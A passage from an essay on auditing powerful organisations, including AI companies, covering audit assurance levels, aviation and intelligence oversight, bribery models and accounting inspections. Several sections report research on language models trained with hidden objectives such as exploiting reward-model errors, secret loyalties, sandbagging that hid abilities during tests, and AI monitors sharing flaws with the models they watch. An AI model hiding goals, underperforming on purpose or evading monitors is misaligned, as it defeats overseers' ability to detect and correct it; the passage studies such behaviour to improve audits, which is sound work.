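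| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, full safety documents, interviews in several departments | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release procedure | Secret training runs; problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to all models, monitoring of computer use, authority to examine anything | The company has not hidden any training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring system; collusion between several parties |
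| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware tests, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits even if it was trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At the lower two levels, the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. That assumption may be reasonable for a customer who worries about careless work, but it is a poor one for somebody who fears that a company's leaders will use AI to seize power, because such leaders would have strong reasons to lie. People who accept concentrated power because it is audited therefore need something close to AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues note that in very high-stakes situations a very sceptical party would not rely even on AAL-3.

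In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. To rule out secret training runs, auditors must account for how the company uses all its computing power, and there is no reliable way to do this yet. They would also need cryptographic records of how the company produced each model. AAL-4 adds chips that can certify what software they have run, and auditors would take some of these chips apart to look for tampering. One of the more promising tools is a secure computing system that lets outsiders test a model without exposing the model or their tests, but by then it had worked only on small models outside commercial use.

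Brundage and colleagues thought that, with large investments, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, though both dates were uncertain. Their very rough estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. A company that spends billions on computing can easily afford this, so money should not be the main obstacle.

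### Searching a model for a hidden objective

An experiment at Anthropic tested how much access matters when there is something to find. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an aim it would not admit to, which was to get high scores from the automatic graders used in training, including by exploiting their errors. The model had first read invented documents about these errors. One document said that the graders gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the model put chocolate in dishes where it did not belong. It also exploited errors that it had read about but never practised exploiting.

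Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three teams could examine its internals and training data, and all three discovered the hidden aim by searching the data, testing the model's behaviour, and using tools that pick out the concepts active inside it. The fourth team could only question the model, and did not find the aim.

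One team's failure is weak evidence, since that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The three successful teams had access to both the internals and the training data, so their success cannot show which helped more.

Later work suggests that auditors need to see the training data. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that black-box audits almost never detected a secret loyalty (a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group), but checks of the training data did flag it.

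Access to a model's internals has proved less useful than the Anthropic experiment might suggest. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as constant flattery or a bias towards one country's interests. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. Those guesses included the right answer in 35.5 percent of attempts when the investigator used only ordinary conversation, and in 58 percent with the best tool, which had another AI system write many varied prompts. Tools for reading the internals helped with some models but slightly lowered the success rate on those that best resisted questioning.

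In *Pando*'s (2026) tests on specially built models, questioning a model worked at least as well as any tool for reading its internals when the model explained its behaviour honestly. Some of these tools helped when the explanation was false or missing, which is the situation an auditor of a dishonest developer has to prepare for. However, *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the success of such tools varies greatly with how researchers trained the test model, even when the hidden behaviour is equally strong. A tool that works well in a laboratory may therefore fail on a company's model.

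False alarms are a further problem. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which one team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which hid some of their abilities during tests. A second team, with access to the models' internals and 160 hours to work, classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one of the two deceptive models and accused all three honest ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, still fewer than random guessing would get on average. The first team had deliberately made the honest models look suspicious, and a company that wanted to discredit its auditors could do the same.

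### When the overseer understands less than the company

An overseer may have all the documents it needs without understanding them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has the legal right to examine every part of a new airliner's design, but it has long had too few engineers to examine everything, so it lets some of the manufacturers' employees carry out checks on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than any outsider could, but the manufacturer pays them.

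The FAA at first delegated 28 of the Boeing 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. An FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who worked under this arrangement.

The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. Boeing first told the FAA that MCAS would act only in rare conditions at high speed. During development, Boeing extended it to lower speeds and made it far more powerful, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor triggered MCAS on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

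An international panel of aviation regulators found in 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, so its staff could not properly assess the system as a whole. The House transportation committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information. It also reported a 2016 survey in which 39 percent of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure.

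The FAA had reasons to delegate. Flying had become extremely safe while the agency relied on manufacturers' engineers, and it could hardly have hired enough of its own. But an overseer that delegates needs enough expertise to decide which checks to keep, and to notice when a design change makes an earlier decision wrong. Someone can repeat a company's safety test without being able to build the product, but it takes more knowledge to notice that the company left out an important test.

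AI auditors have the same difficulty in a much newer field. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs every role that the development team has, because auditors can't judge the work of a role missing from their own team. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the skills to carry out the risk evaluations that a Massachusetts bill would require about every four months. If each evaluation occupied six people for the full four months, as Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will, ten companies would need 60 full-time specialists. Apollo's team will examine only one kind of risk.

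### AI systems as auditors

AI systems could do part of this work. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their AI investigator 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations. Human teams could not run that many, and they cannot repeat an investigation once they know the answer. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so its success rates probably understate what the best models of late 2026 can do.

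The investigator's mistakes resembled those of a badly trained inspector. It often ignored useful tools or used them poorly. When it received summaries of tests by another AI system, it relied on them and asked fewer questions of its own, and its success rate fell from 35.5 to 30.9 percent. It also sometimes misread clear evidence. For example, one model became more and more excitable as a conversation went on, and the investigator mistook this for flattery.

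Before relying on an AI auditor, a regulator could test it on cases with known faults. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) uses such a test, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra looks for flaws that researchers have planted in medical prediction programs. The AI auditor can query the programs but has no access to their files or to the internet. The researchers record everything it does and review any attempts to look inside the testing tool, because finding the answers there would not show that it can detect flaws itself.

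An AI auditor may also share the weaknesses of the system it audits. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that AI monitors are now the main oversight of AI agents inside AI companies, and that developers often build these monitors from their own models. If one monitor misses 10 percent of violations, adding a second with unrelated weaknesses would reduce the share that both miss to 1 percent. But a second monitor built from the same model might miss nearly the same 10 percent. If somebody had given that model a secret loyalty, both monitors might share it.

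Using another developer's model reduces this risk but does not remove it, because companies train their models on much of the same text. The only model strong enough to examine a company's newest system may also be the company's own. People would then have to repeat a random sample of the AI auditor's work, as the engineers in Gujarat did with pollution readings, and that again requires scarce experts.

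### Keeping secrets from everyone except the auditor

Companies have good reasons to limit access. Anyone who steals a model's weights has the model, and details of its safety filters would help criminals get round them. Charnock and colleagues note that even grey-box access can let outsiders work out a model's size and design, and that evaluators who work for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Records of how people use a chatbot contain private conversations. Auditors also have secrets to protect, including their tests, because a company that sees these in advance can train its model to pass. *Position* (2025), a paper on the external evaluation of AI, argues that current arrangements do too little to protect auditors' secrets.

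Governments face the same conflict. The Additional Protocol allows "managed access", under which a country may, for example, cover unrelated equipment, as long as inspectors can still verify what they came to check. Fear of spying is sometimes justified. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on its government. Iran now cites security concerns and an American reward for nuclear information among its reasons for refusing access. Honest and dishonest governments could both give such reasons, so inspectors need to protect secrets well enough that only a dishonest government would have grounds to refuse.

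Many of the necessary methods are routine in other industries. Auditors can read sensitive documents in a supervised room at the company, on its own computers, under a confidentiality agreement and with accounts that expire when the work ends. A log can record every file they open. A controlled interface can let them analyze the model without holding a copy of its weights. The company should not be able to watch or influence the tests. If it still refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to treat the refusal as evidence against the company, which is called an adverse inference.

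Somebody also has to judge which reasons are good. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes a plan by the researcher Deb Raji for a regulator to arrange access for certified auditors. Companies had been avoiding outside scrutiny, and some had taken legal action to stop auditors from gathering data.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that the public should get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board, and in some cases regulators, receive the full text. This leaves open who does the redacting. Krywko reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has offered embedded evaluators the right to publish, but that Anthropic could remove material that is proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, though not findings merely because they were unfavourable. The law professor Lilian Edwards still expects redaction to become a political and commercial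 matter. The public could not tell whether a redaction was improper without seeing the removed text. A regulator with the full report could compare the two versions and rule on disputes.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI includes a more modest safeguard, the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Readers can then find out which parts of the company the evaluators did not see.

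## What happens after the auditor finds wrongdoing?

Who has to act on a finding of wrongdoing depends on the overseer's powers. The table lists these from weakest to strongest.

| Overseer's power | Who must act next | How the chain can break |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | The power holder, or the minister or board that receives the report | The recipient keeps it secret and does nothing |
| Public report | Voters, journalists, customers or legislators | Few people hear of it, or those who do have no hold on the power holder |
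| Recommendation that must be answered | The power holder, which must accept it or explain its refusal | It refuses, or accepts and then delays for years |
| Referral to a prosecutor | The prosecutor, then a court | The prosecutor answers to the power holder, or cannot use the evidence |
| Fine | The power holder, with a court to enforce payment | The power holder treats the fine as a business cost, or appeals for years |
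| Order to stop | The people who carry out the activity, and the police if they refuse | They ignore the order, or a court suspends it while the harm continues |

The ranking roughly reflects how much an overseer can achieve without help, but a public report that causes a president to lose an election does more than a small fine.

When an oversight body refers wrongdoing to a prosecutor, its own investigation can make the prosecution fail. In 1987, Congress wanted to hear from Oliver North, a White House aide involved in secret arms sales to Iran, so it promised that prosecutors would not use his testimony against him. A jury convicted him in 1989, but an appeals court set the convictions aside a year later because his televised testimony might have influenced witnesses at the trial.

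Fines can fail to deter abuse even when the company pays them. Facebook's share price rose in July 2019 on the news that it would pay a record $5 billion for privacy violations, in a year when it took in about $70 billion. As the deterrence calculation showed, a penalty has to be large compared with what the abuse brings in.

### What publication did to corrupt mayors

When an audit report is made public, the next step is up to voters. Brazil chose which municipalities to audit by lottery, which made it possible to measure what voters do. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) compares 205 mayors whose municipalities were audited before the October 2004 municipal elections with 168 whose municipalities were audited afterward. All of the mayors were in their first term and could run again.

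Among mayors with three violations, the lottery randomly determined whether voters learned about the violations before or after the election. Comparing these mayors with each other was more informative than comparing corrupt mayors with honest ones, because corrupt mayors may differ in other ways, for example by spending stolen money on their campaigns.

On average, mayors with early audits did slightly worse, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The average combined opposite effects on honest and corrupt mayors. In the analysis that Ferraz and Finan prefer, an early audit lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points if auditors had found two violations and by almost 14 points if they had found three. About 43 percent of mayors in the comparison group won re-election. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance by the usual standard. It also leaves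 out eleven municipalities with more than five violations, and including them weakens the effect.

Voters seem to have expected some corruption, so the effect of publishing an audit depended on whether the findings were worse than they already believed. A mayor lost little support over a single violation, which was about typical, and a clean report may have helped.

The effect on elections also depended on whether voters heard the findings. Three violations reduced a mayor's chance of re-election by about 16 points in places with one local AM radio station and by about 4 points in places with none. Where there was a local station, a clean report raised the chance by 17 points. The lottery did not assign radio stations, so places with radio may have differed in other ways, but the result held when Ferraz and Finan accounted for income, literacy and several other factors. Rival candidates also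 spread the findings. In Viçosa, in the state of Alagoas, the challenger showed the audit report on a large screen in the town centre and beat the mayor by 200 votes.

About one in five of the mayors with three published violations still won re-election. Voters could not vote out the 40 percent of Brazilian mayors who had reached their term limit. The auditors also sent their reports to prosecutors. Avis and colleagues later estimated that fear of legal action reduced corruption more than elections did, which suggests that involving prosecutors mattered.

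### An investigator that can only recommend

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and major accidents on railways, roads, ships and pipelines. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* requires the Secretary of Transportation to reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation the board sends him, and to give reasons for any refusal. The board publishes the replies in a free database.

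Most recipients of National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommendations carry them out. *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations Through Content and Sentiment* (Roggow, 2025) cites a former NTSB official, who counted nearly 9,000 recommendations from 1967 to 1995 and said recipients had accepted and implemented more than 80 percent of them. The board gave a similar figure for its first 50 years, according to FleetOwner's *NTSB celebrates 50 years of saving lives*.

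In these percentages, a new line in a maintenance manual counts the same as an expensive device in every cockpit. The record of the FAA, which receives most of the board's aviation recommendations, looks worse in recent decades. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that nearly a quarter of the recommendations to the FAA since 2000 had either ended in a response the board considered unacceptable or been replaced by a new recommendation after another crash. At the end of 2025, 60 recommendations to the FAA were still open after an unacceptable response, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

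There is little research on why recommendations succeed or fail, as Roggow notes, so the explanations are mostly informed opinion. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Planes, Trains & Automobiles* credits the board's thorough investigations, which make its conclusions credible. In *Finding the Right Answers*, the board's chairman, Hart (2017), wrote that independence both limits and strengthens the board. Congress had separated it from the regulators so that it could criticise them. The duty to reply in public probably helps too, because if an official refuses a recommendation, reporters can find the signed explanation after a later crash.

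Recipients who refuse the board's recommendations usually do so because of money, politics or the limits of technology, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Transportation safety board urges changes but can't require them* (2009). In 2019, for example, the board asked the FAA to put all commercial air tours in aeroplanes and helicopters under one set of national standards. The FAA answered that its existing approach and a new rule on safety management dealt with the problem. The board disagreed, but closed the recommendation in 2025 because the FAA planned no further action.

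Refusing a recommendation can lead to deaths. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB's list of causes included the FAA's failure "to implement previous NTSB recommendations, including ADS-B In", a system that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are.

The transportation secretary acted immediately on the board's urgent recommendations that March. Action on the 50 recommendations in its final report, adopted in January 2026, has been slower. Six months later, the NTSB's chair complained that the country was no closer to fixing many of the serious problems. The Air Current reported that the FAA had put off any change to the number of hourly arrivals at the airport until after an analysis in 2027. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that in November, almost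 22 months after the crash, House and Senate negotiators agreed to require ADS-B In but were still arguing about military aircraft.

### The Senate and the CIA

Airlines and manufacturers rarely try to stop the NTSB from publishing, but the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had the motive and the means to resist its overseer. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons and tortured some of them. The agency's own inspector general described abuses in a classified report in 2004, but the programme continued in modified form for several more years.

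In March 2009, the Senate's intelligence committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate the CIA after learning that the agency had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. The committee could issue subpoenas and had a say in the agency's budget, which gave it more formal power than almost any auditor. But it agreed to read the documents in a building the CIA had leased, on computers the CIA had supplied.

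The committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, said that in 2010 the CIA removed more than 900 documents or pages from those computers without telling the committee. The Senate staff also found an internal CIA review that supported some of their criticisms. The agency searched the committee's side of the computer network to learn how the staff had obtained the review, and its acting chief lawyer reported them to the Justice Department for a possible crime. In July 2014, the CIA's inspector general found that five agency employees had improperly gained access to the network. The CIA's director apologised. The Justice Department charged nobody on either side, and a review board appointed by the CIA recommended no punishment.

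The committee had approved its report, more than 6,000 pages long, in December 2012. It concluded that the CIA's harsh interrogation methods were not an effective way to get intelligence and that the agency had misled the White House, Congress and the Justice Department. The CIA admitted mistakes but rejected much of this. Because the report was classified, the committee could not simply publish it, and the White House gave the CIA the leading role in deciding what to black out. After months of argument, the committee released a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014, but the full report stayed secret.

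The CIA's defenders had a serious complaint about fairness, because the committee interviewed none of the officials it criticised and relied on documents and earlier interviews. It did so because a Justice Department criminal investigation had made CIA officers unwilling to talk. That investigation also led the committee's Republicans to withdraw from the inquiry. Prosecutors closed the criminal investigation in 2012 without charging anyone.

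Publication did contribute to a change in the law. In 2015, Congress limited all government interrogators to the methods in the army's manual. President Obama had already ordered this in 2009, but a later president could have cancelled his order.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Companies can also give an overseer binding powers voluntarily. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up an Oversight Board that began taking cases in 2020. The board reviews Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Meta funds the board through a trust so that the company cannot easily cut off the money after an unwelcome ruling. A ruling on a single post binds Meta unless carrying it out would break the law. The board's policy recommendations are advisory, but Meta must respond to them within 60 days.

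In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board ordered the company to remove a Facebook video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. The board also advised Meta to suspend his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video as ordered but did not follow the advice to suspend the accounts.

Meta has generally carried out the Oversight Board's binding rulings. By late 2025, the board had also made more than 300 policy recommendations, and it counted about three-quarters of them as at least partly implemented or in progress. That resembles the NTSB's record, but "in progress" may mean that Meta has done very little, and the board depends largely on Meta for information about its progress.

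In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, relax its rules on hateful speech and reduce automatic enforcement against less serious violations. The changes affected far more posts than the few dozen cases Meta's Oversight Board decides each year, and the board could not block them. In April it criticised Meta for acting hastily and called on the company to assess the effects on human rights. Meta could comply with every ruling on individual posts while changing the rules that applied to the rest. When a power holder promises to obey an overseer, it therefore matters whether the promise covers its most important decisions.

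### Should the same body investigate and punish?

Aviation provides the best argument against giving investigators the power to punish. A pilot who has made a mistake may be the only person who knows why, and is more likely to explain it to someone who cannot take away their licence. When the FAA set up a system for reporting safety problems in the 1970s, it soon handed the reports to NASA, because pilots did not trust the body that could punish them. US law likewise bars using NTSB accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

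Separation is also fairer to the accused. Investigators who have spent two years building a case will find it hard to admit they were wrong, for the same reasons that auditors come to believe their clients. A judge who had no part in the investigation can look at the evidence afresh. A body that can search, accuse, convict and punish also holds a great deal of power itself, which again raises Hobbes's question of who will protect people from it.

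The case for letting an auditor enforce its own findings is that power holders can otherwise ignore them. The FAA ignored some of the NTSB's warnings for years, and Meta changed its policies without its Oversight Board's approval. Separating investigation from enforcement also makes the process easier to block, since a power holder needs to control only one of the bodies involved. If a president can dismiss the prosecutor, an inspector general's referral is unlikely to lead to charges against the president.

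The case for sparing people punishment so that they speak candidly is strongest for accidents. Most pilots want to prevent the next crash, so they have a reason to talk once they no longer fear punishment. Someone who has deliberately abused power has no such reason, and will mislead a friendly investigator as readily as a prosecutor. Their subordinates may still talk if the investigator can protect them. In cases of deliberate abuse, it therefore makes sense to protect junior witnesses but not the leaders.

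When one body investigates and another decides how to act on the findings, the law can require the second body to respond. It could give a regulator or court 60 days to act on a serious finding, require it to publish its reasons if it does nothing, and allow the investigator to challenge a refusal before a judge. The US Secretary of Transportation has a weaker duty to reply to the NTSB's recommendations, because the NTSB cannot appeal if the Secretary rejects them. A law requiring a response works only if the regulator or court is as independent of the power holder as the investigator is.

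### The power to halt

This process can come too late for harms that are irreversible. A court can order a company to pay underpaid staff what they are owed, even years later, but it can't undo a death, the release of a dangerous virus or the theft of an AI model's weights. For this reason, some proposed AI laws would let a government block a dangerous model before its release.

How much evidence an overseer should require before ordering a halt depends on the size of the possible harm and whether it can be repaired. Suppose a halt costs $10 million and would certainly prevent the harm. If the harm would cost $20 million to repair, halting is worthwhile only when the chance of harm is above 50 percent. If the harm is a permanent loss worth $10 billion, a chance above 0.1 percent is enough. When the harm is repairable, the overseer can also wait for better evidence and step in later.

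An overseer with the power to halt an activity may not use it. After the first of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, an FAA analysis estimated that there could be about 15 more over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the design. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first and killed 157 people.

An overseer that acts on small risks will mostly halt harmless things. If it intervenes whenever the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent, and its estimates are accurate, 99 of every 100 halts will have been unnecessary. The people it stops therefore need a quick way to challenge the order.

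In the US, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can immediately suspend a pilot's or airline's licence in an emergency. The licence holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which acts as a court in these cases, and can ask it to decide within five days whether there is an emergency. The NTSB received nine of these challenges to the FAA's claim of an emergency in 2025 and upheld one. A judge must hold a hearing on the suspension within 30 days, and if either side appeals to the full board, it must rule within 60 days of the original appeal. The suspension normally stays in force during this process. It needs to when the harm would be permanent, because otherwise a dangerous operator could keep flying just by filing an appeal.

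A large company or government project would take longer to examine than a pilot's licence, but the halt should still end on a fixed date unless a court renews it. Without such a limit, an overseer could shut down a project indefinitely on a suspicion it never had to prove. Days on which the power holder withholds records should not count toward the limit, so that it cannot stall until the halt expires.

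Stopping an activity can also cause permanent harm, for example if a hospital or a country's air defences depend on it. The overseer and the power holder should agree in advance on which activities can be stopped safely. An AI company could probably pause the training of a new model for a month without cutting off the hospitals that use its existing one.

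## Who checks the auditor?

An overseer with the power to halt a project can misuse that power, and one that can only report may take a bribe or neglect its work. If power needs an overseer because power corrupts, the overseer seems to need one too, and so does the overseer's overseer. The Roman poet Juvenal raised this problem about husbands who hire guards to watch their wives and then cannot trust the guards. Hobbes later raised it about a judge placed above a king.

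In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) agreed that enforcement would be impossible if it required an endless chain of guardians. But he observed that people enforce many rules reasonably well, so the chain must be able to end somewhere.

The chain of auditors can end with people who want the rules kept. Hurwicz called them intervenors and thought they existed but were rare, such as judges who honestly try to apply the constitution. They need power, money or public respect as well as good intentions. Selfish people can also enforce the rules. In one of Hurwicz's examples, the staff of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Senior judicial officials then set up a sting operation that led to arrests. Nobody had elected these officials, but the operation advanced their careers and protected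 them from blame.

Voters can also act as the final check on auditors, because they can remove the politicians who supervise them. This works better when the evidence is public, since voters need to know what the auditors did. Publication also lets journalists, academics and rival auditors look for mistakes. Rivalry between auditors helps if they compete for a reputation for finding faults, but not if they compete for the favour of those they inspect.

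Hurwicz also suggested that guardians could watch one another in a circle. With three guards, the first protects the treasure and checks on the third, the second checks on the first, and the third checks on the second. Bruno Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objected that this arrangement invites collusion, because each guard has indirect power over the guard who watches him. Madison's three departments of government also check one another in a circle, and he relied on their conflicting ambitions to prevent collusion.

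### The price of an auditor's silence

In 1986, the economist Jean Tirole published a model of collusion with a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of something the agent wants to hide. The supervisor can conceal this proof but cannot forge it, so the agent may offer a bribe for silence. The principal can prevent this by making an honest report worth at least as much to the supervisor as the bribe.

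Suppose a power holder keeps a gain of G if the auditor clears it, but loses that gain and pays a penalty of F if the auditor reports it. The auditor's silence is then worth G + F to the power holder, which will offer a bribe of up to that amount. Bribes are awkward to pay and risky to spend, so only a fraction k of their value reaches the auditor. To deter bribery, the auditor's reward for an honest report must therefore be at least k(G + F).

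With G = 10, F = 40 and k = 0.5, the reward must be 25. Back-checks like those in Gujarat can replace part of it. If an independent inspector repeats 20 percent of audits and an auditor caught in a false report loses 75, a lying auditor loses 15 on average, so a reward of 10 is enough.

Heavier penalties for the power holder raise the bribe to the auditor. If the penalty F increases from 40 to 90, the auditor's silence is worth 100 to the power holder, and the reward for honest reporting must rise from 10 to 35. A government that increases penalties without changing the auditor's incentives may therefore get fewer honest reports.

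This calculation assumes that the back-checks are honest and always find the abuse. It also ignores that a power holder will pay less for silence if there is a 20 percent chance of being caught anyway. Including this effect lowers the maximum bribe from 50 to 40 and the necessary reward from 10 to 5. Real collusion may also involve no explicit bribe, only an understanding that builds up over years.

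The calculation also assumes that the auditor already has the evidence and cannot invent any. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extended Tirole's model to cases where the agent pays the supervisor not to look for evidence. If the auditor can invent evidence, a reward for every finding gives it a reason to accuse innocent people, or to demand money for not accusing them.

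The danger of false accusations makes a long chain of guardians very expensive. Strulovici studied a chain in which each guardian can investigate the previous one, accuse them without investigating, or take a bribe to stay silent. To prevent bribery, the reward for an accusation must be at least as large as the penalty the accused would suffer. To prevent false accusations, the accuser must face an expected penalty at least as large as the reward. Since the next guardian will miss some lies, the actual penalty must be larger than the reward. The next guardian's reward must then match that penalty, and so on up the chain.

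For example, suppose the first reward is 50 and each guardian detects 80 percent of false accusations. The penalty for a false accusation and the second guardian's reward must then both be at least 62.5. By the tenth guardian, the reward has reached about 370. Strulovici proved that, under his assumptions, nobody in the chain investigates honestly if rewards cannot grow without limit.

But Strulovici assumed that guardians have no ethical motives and that a bribe loses none of its value when it is paid (k = 1). If half the value is lost, each reward only has to match half of the previous penalty. In the same example, the second reward falls to about 31 and the third to about 20, although no reward can fall below the amount that makes investigating worthwhile. Making bribes harder to pay, such as by restricting auditors' later jobs, may therefore achieve more than adding another layer of guardians.

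No realistic reward may be enough for the largest abuses. With a gain of 1,000, a penalty of 40 and no back-checks, the auditor's reward would have to be 520. Someone about to take over a country can offer the auditor a ministry. An auditor who refuses such an offer probably does so out of conscience or fear of what the new rulers would do, rather than for a bonus.

### Testing auditors with planted violations

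Even an auditor who hasn't been bribed may not bother to look. Paying for every reported violation encourages false reports, while a flat fee pays the auditor even for doing nothing. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, David Rahman (2012) proposed a contract that gives the monitor a reason to look and to tell the truth.

In the paper's working version, Rahman (2010) used the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to compare the cash in the till with the bills. Ann sometimes secretly takes money out. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which report will get him paid.

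The payments must make guessing unattractive. Suppose Ann takes money on 10 percent of nights. She could pay Bob 10 for correctly reporting a mismatch and about 1.11 for correctly reporting none. If Bob always gives the same answer without looking, he earns 1 a night on average, whichever answer he chooses. If he counts the money every night, he earns 2 on average. Counting is worthwhile if he would accept less than 1 a night for the extra effort.

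Airport security agencies use the same idea when they try to smuggle fake weapons past their own inspectors or add images of bombs to X-ray screens. Some police departments have dropped wallets full of marked money near randomly chosen officers to see whether the officers would turn in the money. A regulator could test AI auditors by giving them a model with a hidden objective, like the one Anthropic's researchers trained, without telling them it was a test.

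Rahman acknowledged that collusion defeats the contract. If the people being monitored know which violations are planted, they can tell the monitor, so a company that helped prepare a test could warn its auditor. Ann's simple contract also fails if a waiter steals money on a night when she has taken none, because Bob loses his wage for reporting the theft. A real audit scheme would also have to pay for reports of real violations, after someone had verified them.

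### How the United States inspects its auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the regulator created after Enron, checks the work of American audit firms. Every year it inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits and examine whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. In 2025 they reviewed 64 audits at each of the four largest firms.

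A firm has 30 days to dispute a draft report before the PCAOB publishes the final version. The board publishes its criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm fails to satisfy it within 12 months that the problems are fixed (PCAOB, 2026). This gives the firm a reason to improve, but clients may not hear about a serious weakness for a year.

The main measure is the deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence. For the Big Four it was 12 percent in 2020 and 16 percent in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025). It rose to 26 percent in 2022 and 2023 and fell to 20 percent in 2024. Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, reports 8 percent for 2025. The next two largest firms, BDO and Grant Thornton,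 had rates of 34 and 33 percent.

A company's accounts can be correct even if the audit was deficient. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* notes that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led to a correction of published accounts. The centre represents the audit profession, which has an interest in making deficiencies look harmless. But it is right to say that deficiency rates are hard to compare between years, because inspectors choose particular audits and risky areas instead of a representative sample.

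For this reason, falling deficiency rates are weak evidence that inspections improve audits. In 2016, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux found better evidence by studying foreign companies listed in the United States. Some countries did not let the PCAOB inspect their audit firms. Auditors it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. The countries may have differed in other ways, so this evidence is less conclusive than an experiment like the one in Gujarat.

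The sharp fall in 2025 coincided with political pressure on the PCAOB. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the PCAOB, replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget and staff. The House of Representatives had voted to abolish the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision from the bill. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 and its fines halved to about $17.6 million. In June 2026, the PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, set out plans to overhaul inspections (Cohn, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*, 2026).

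George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, suspects that inspectors' findings about the Big Four were removed before publication, possibly by the board or the SEC after the firms objected. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he notes that Ernst & Young's deficiency rate fell from 28 percent to 5 percent in a year, and he puts the odds of this happening by chance at 1 in 6,000. The Big Four's reports were also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. Logothetis and his chief of staff used to work at Ernst & Young, as did the SEC's chief accountant, and Kramer wants confirmation that all three stayed out of decisions about the firm.

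Kramer admits that this is speculation. His odds rule out luck only if inspectors chose similar audits in both years, and they do not rule out a real improvement. The 8 percent rate is also less surprising given that it was 12 percent in 2020. In October, PCAOB staff reported improvement across a broad range of firms (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*), but this is not independent confirmation. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that an international survey of audit regulators found slightly more problems in 2025 than the year before.

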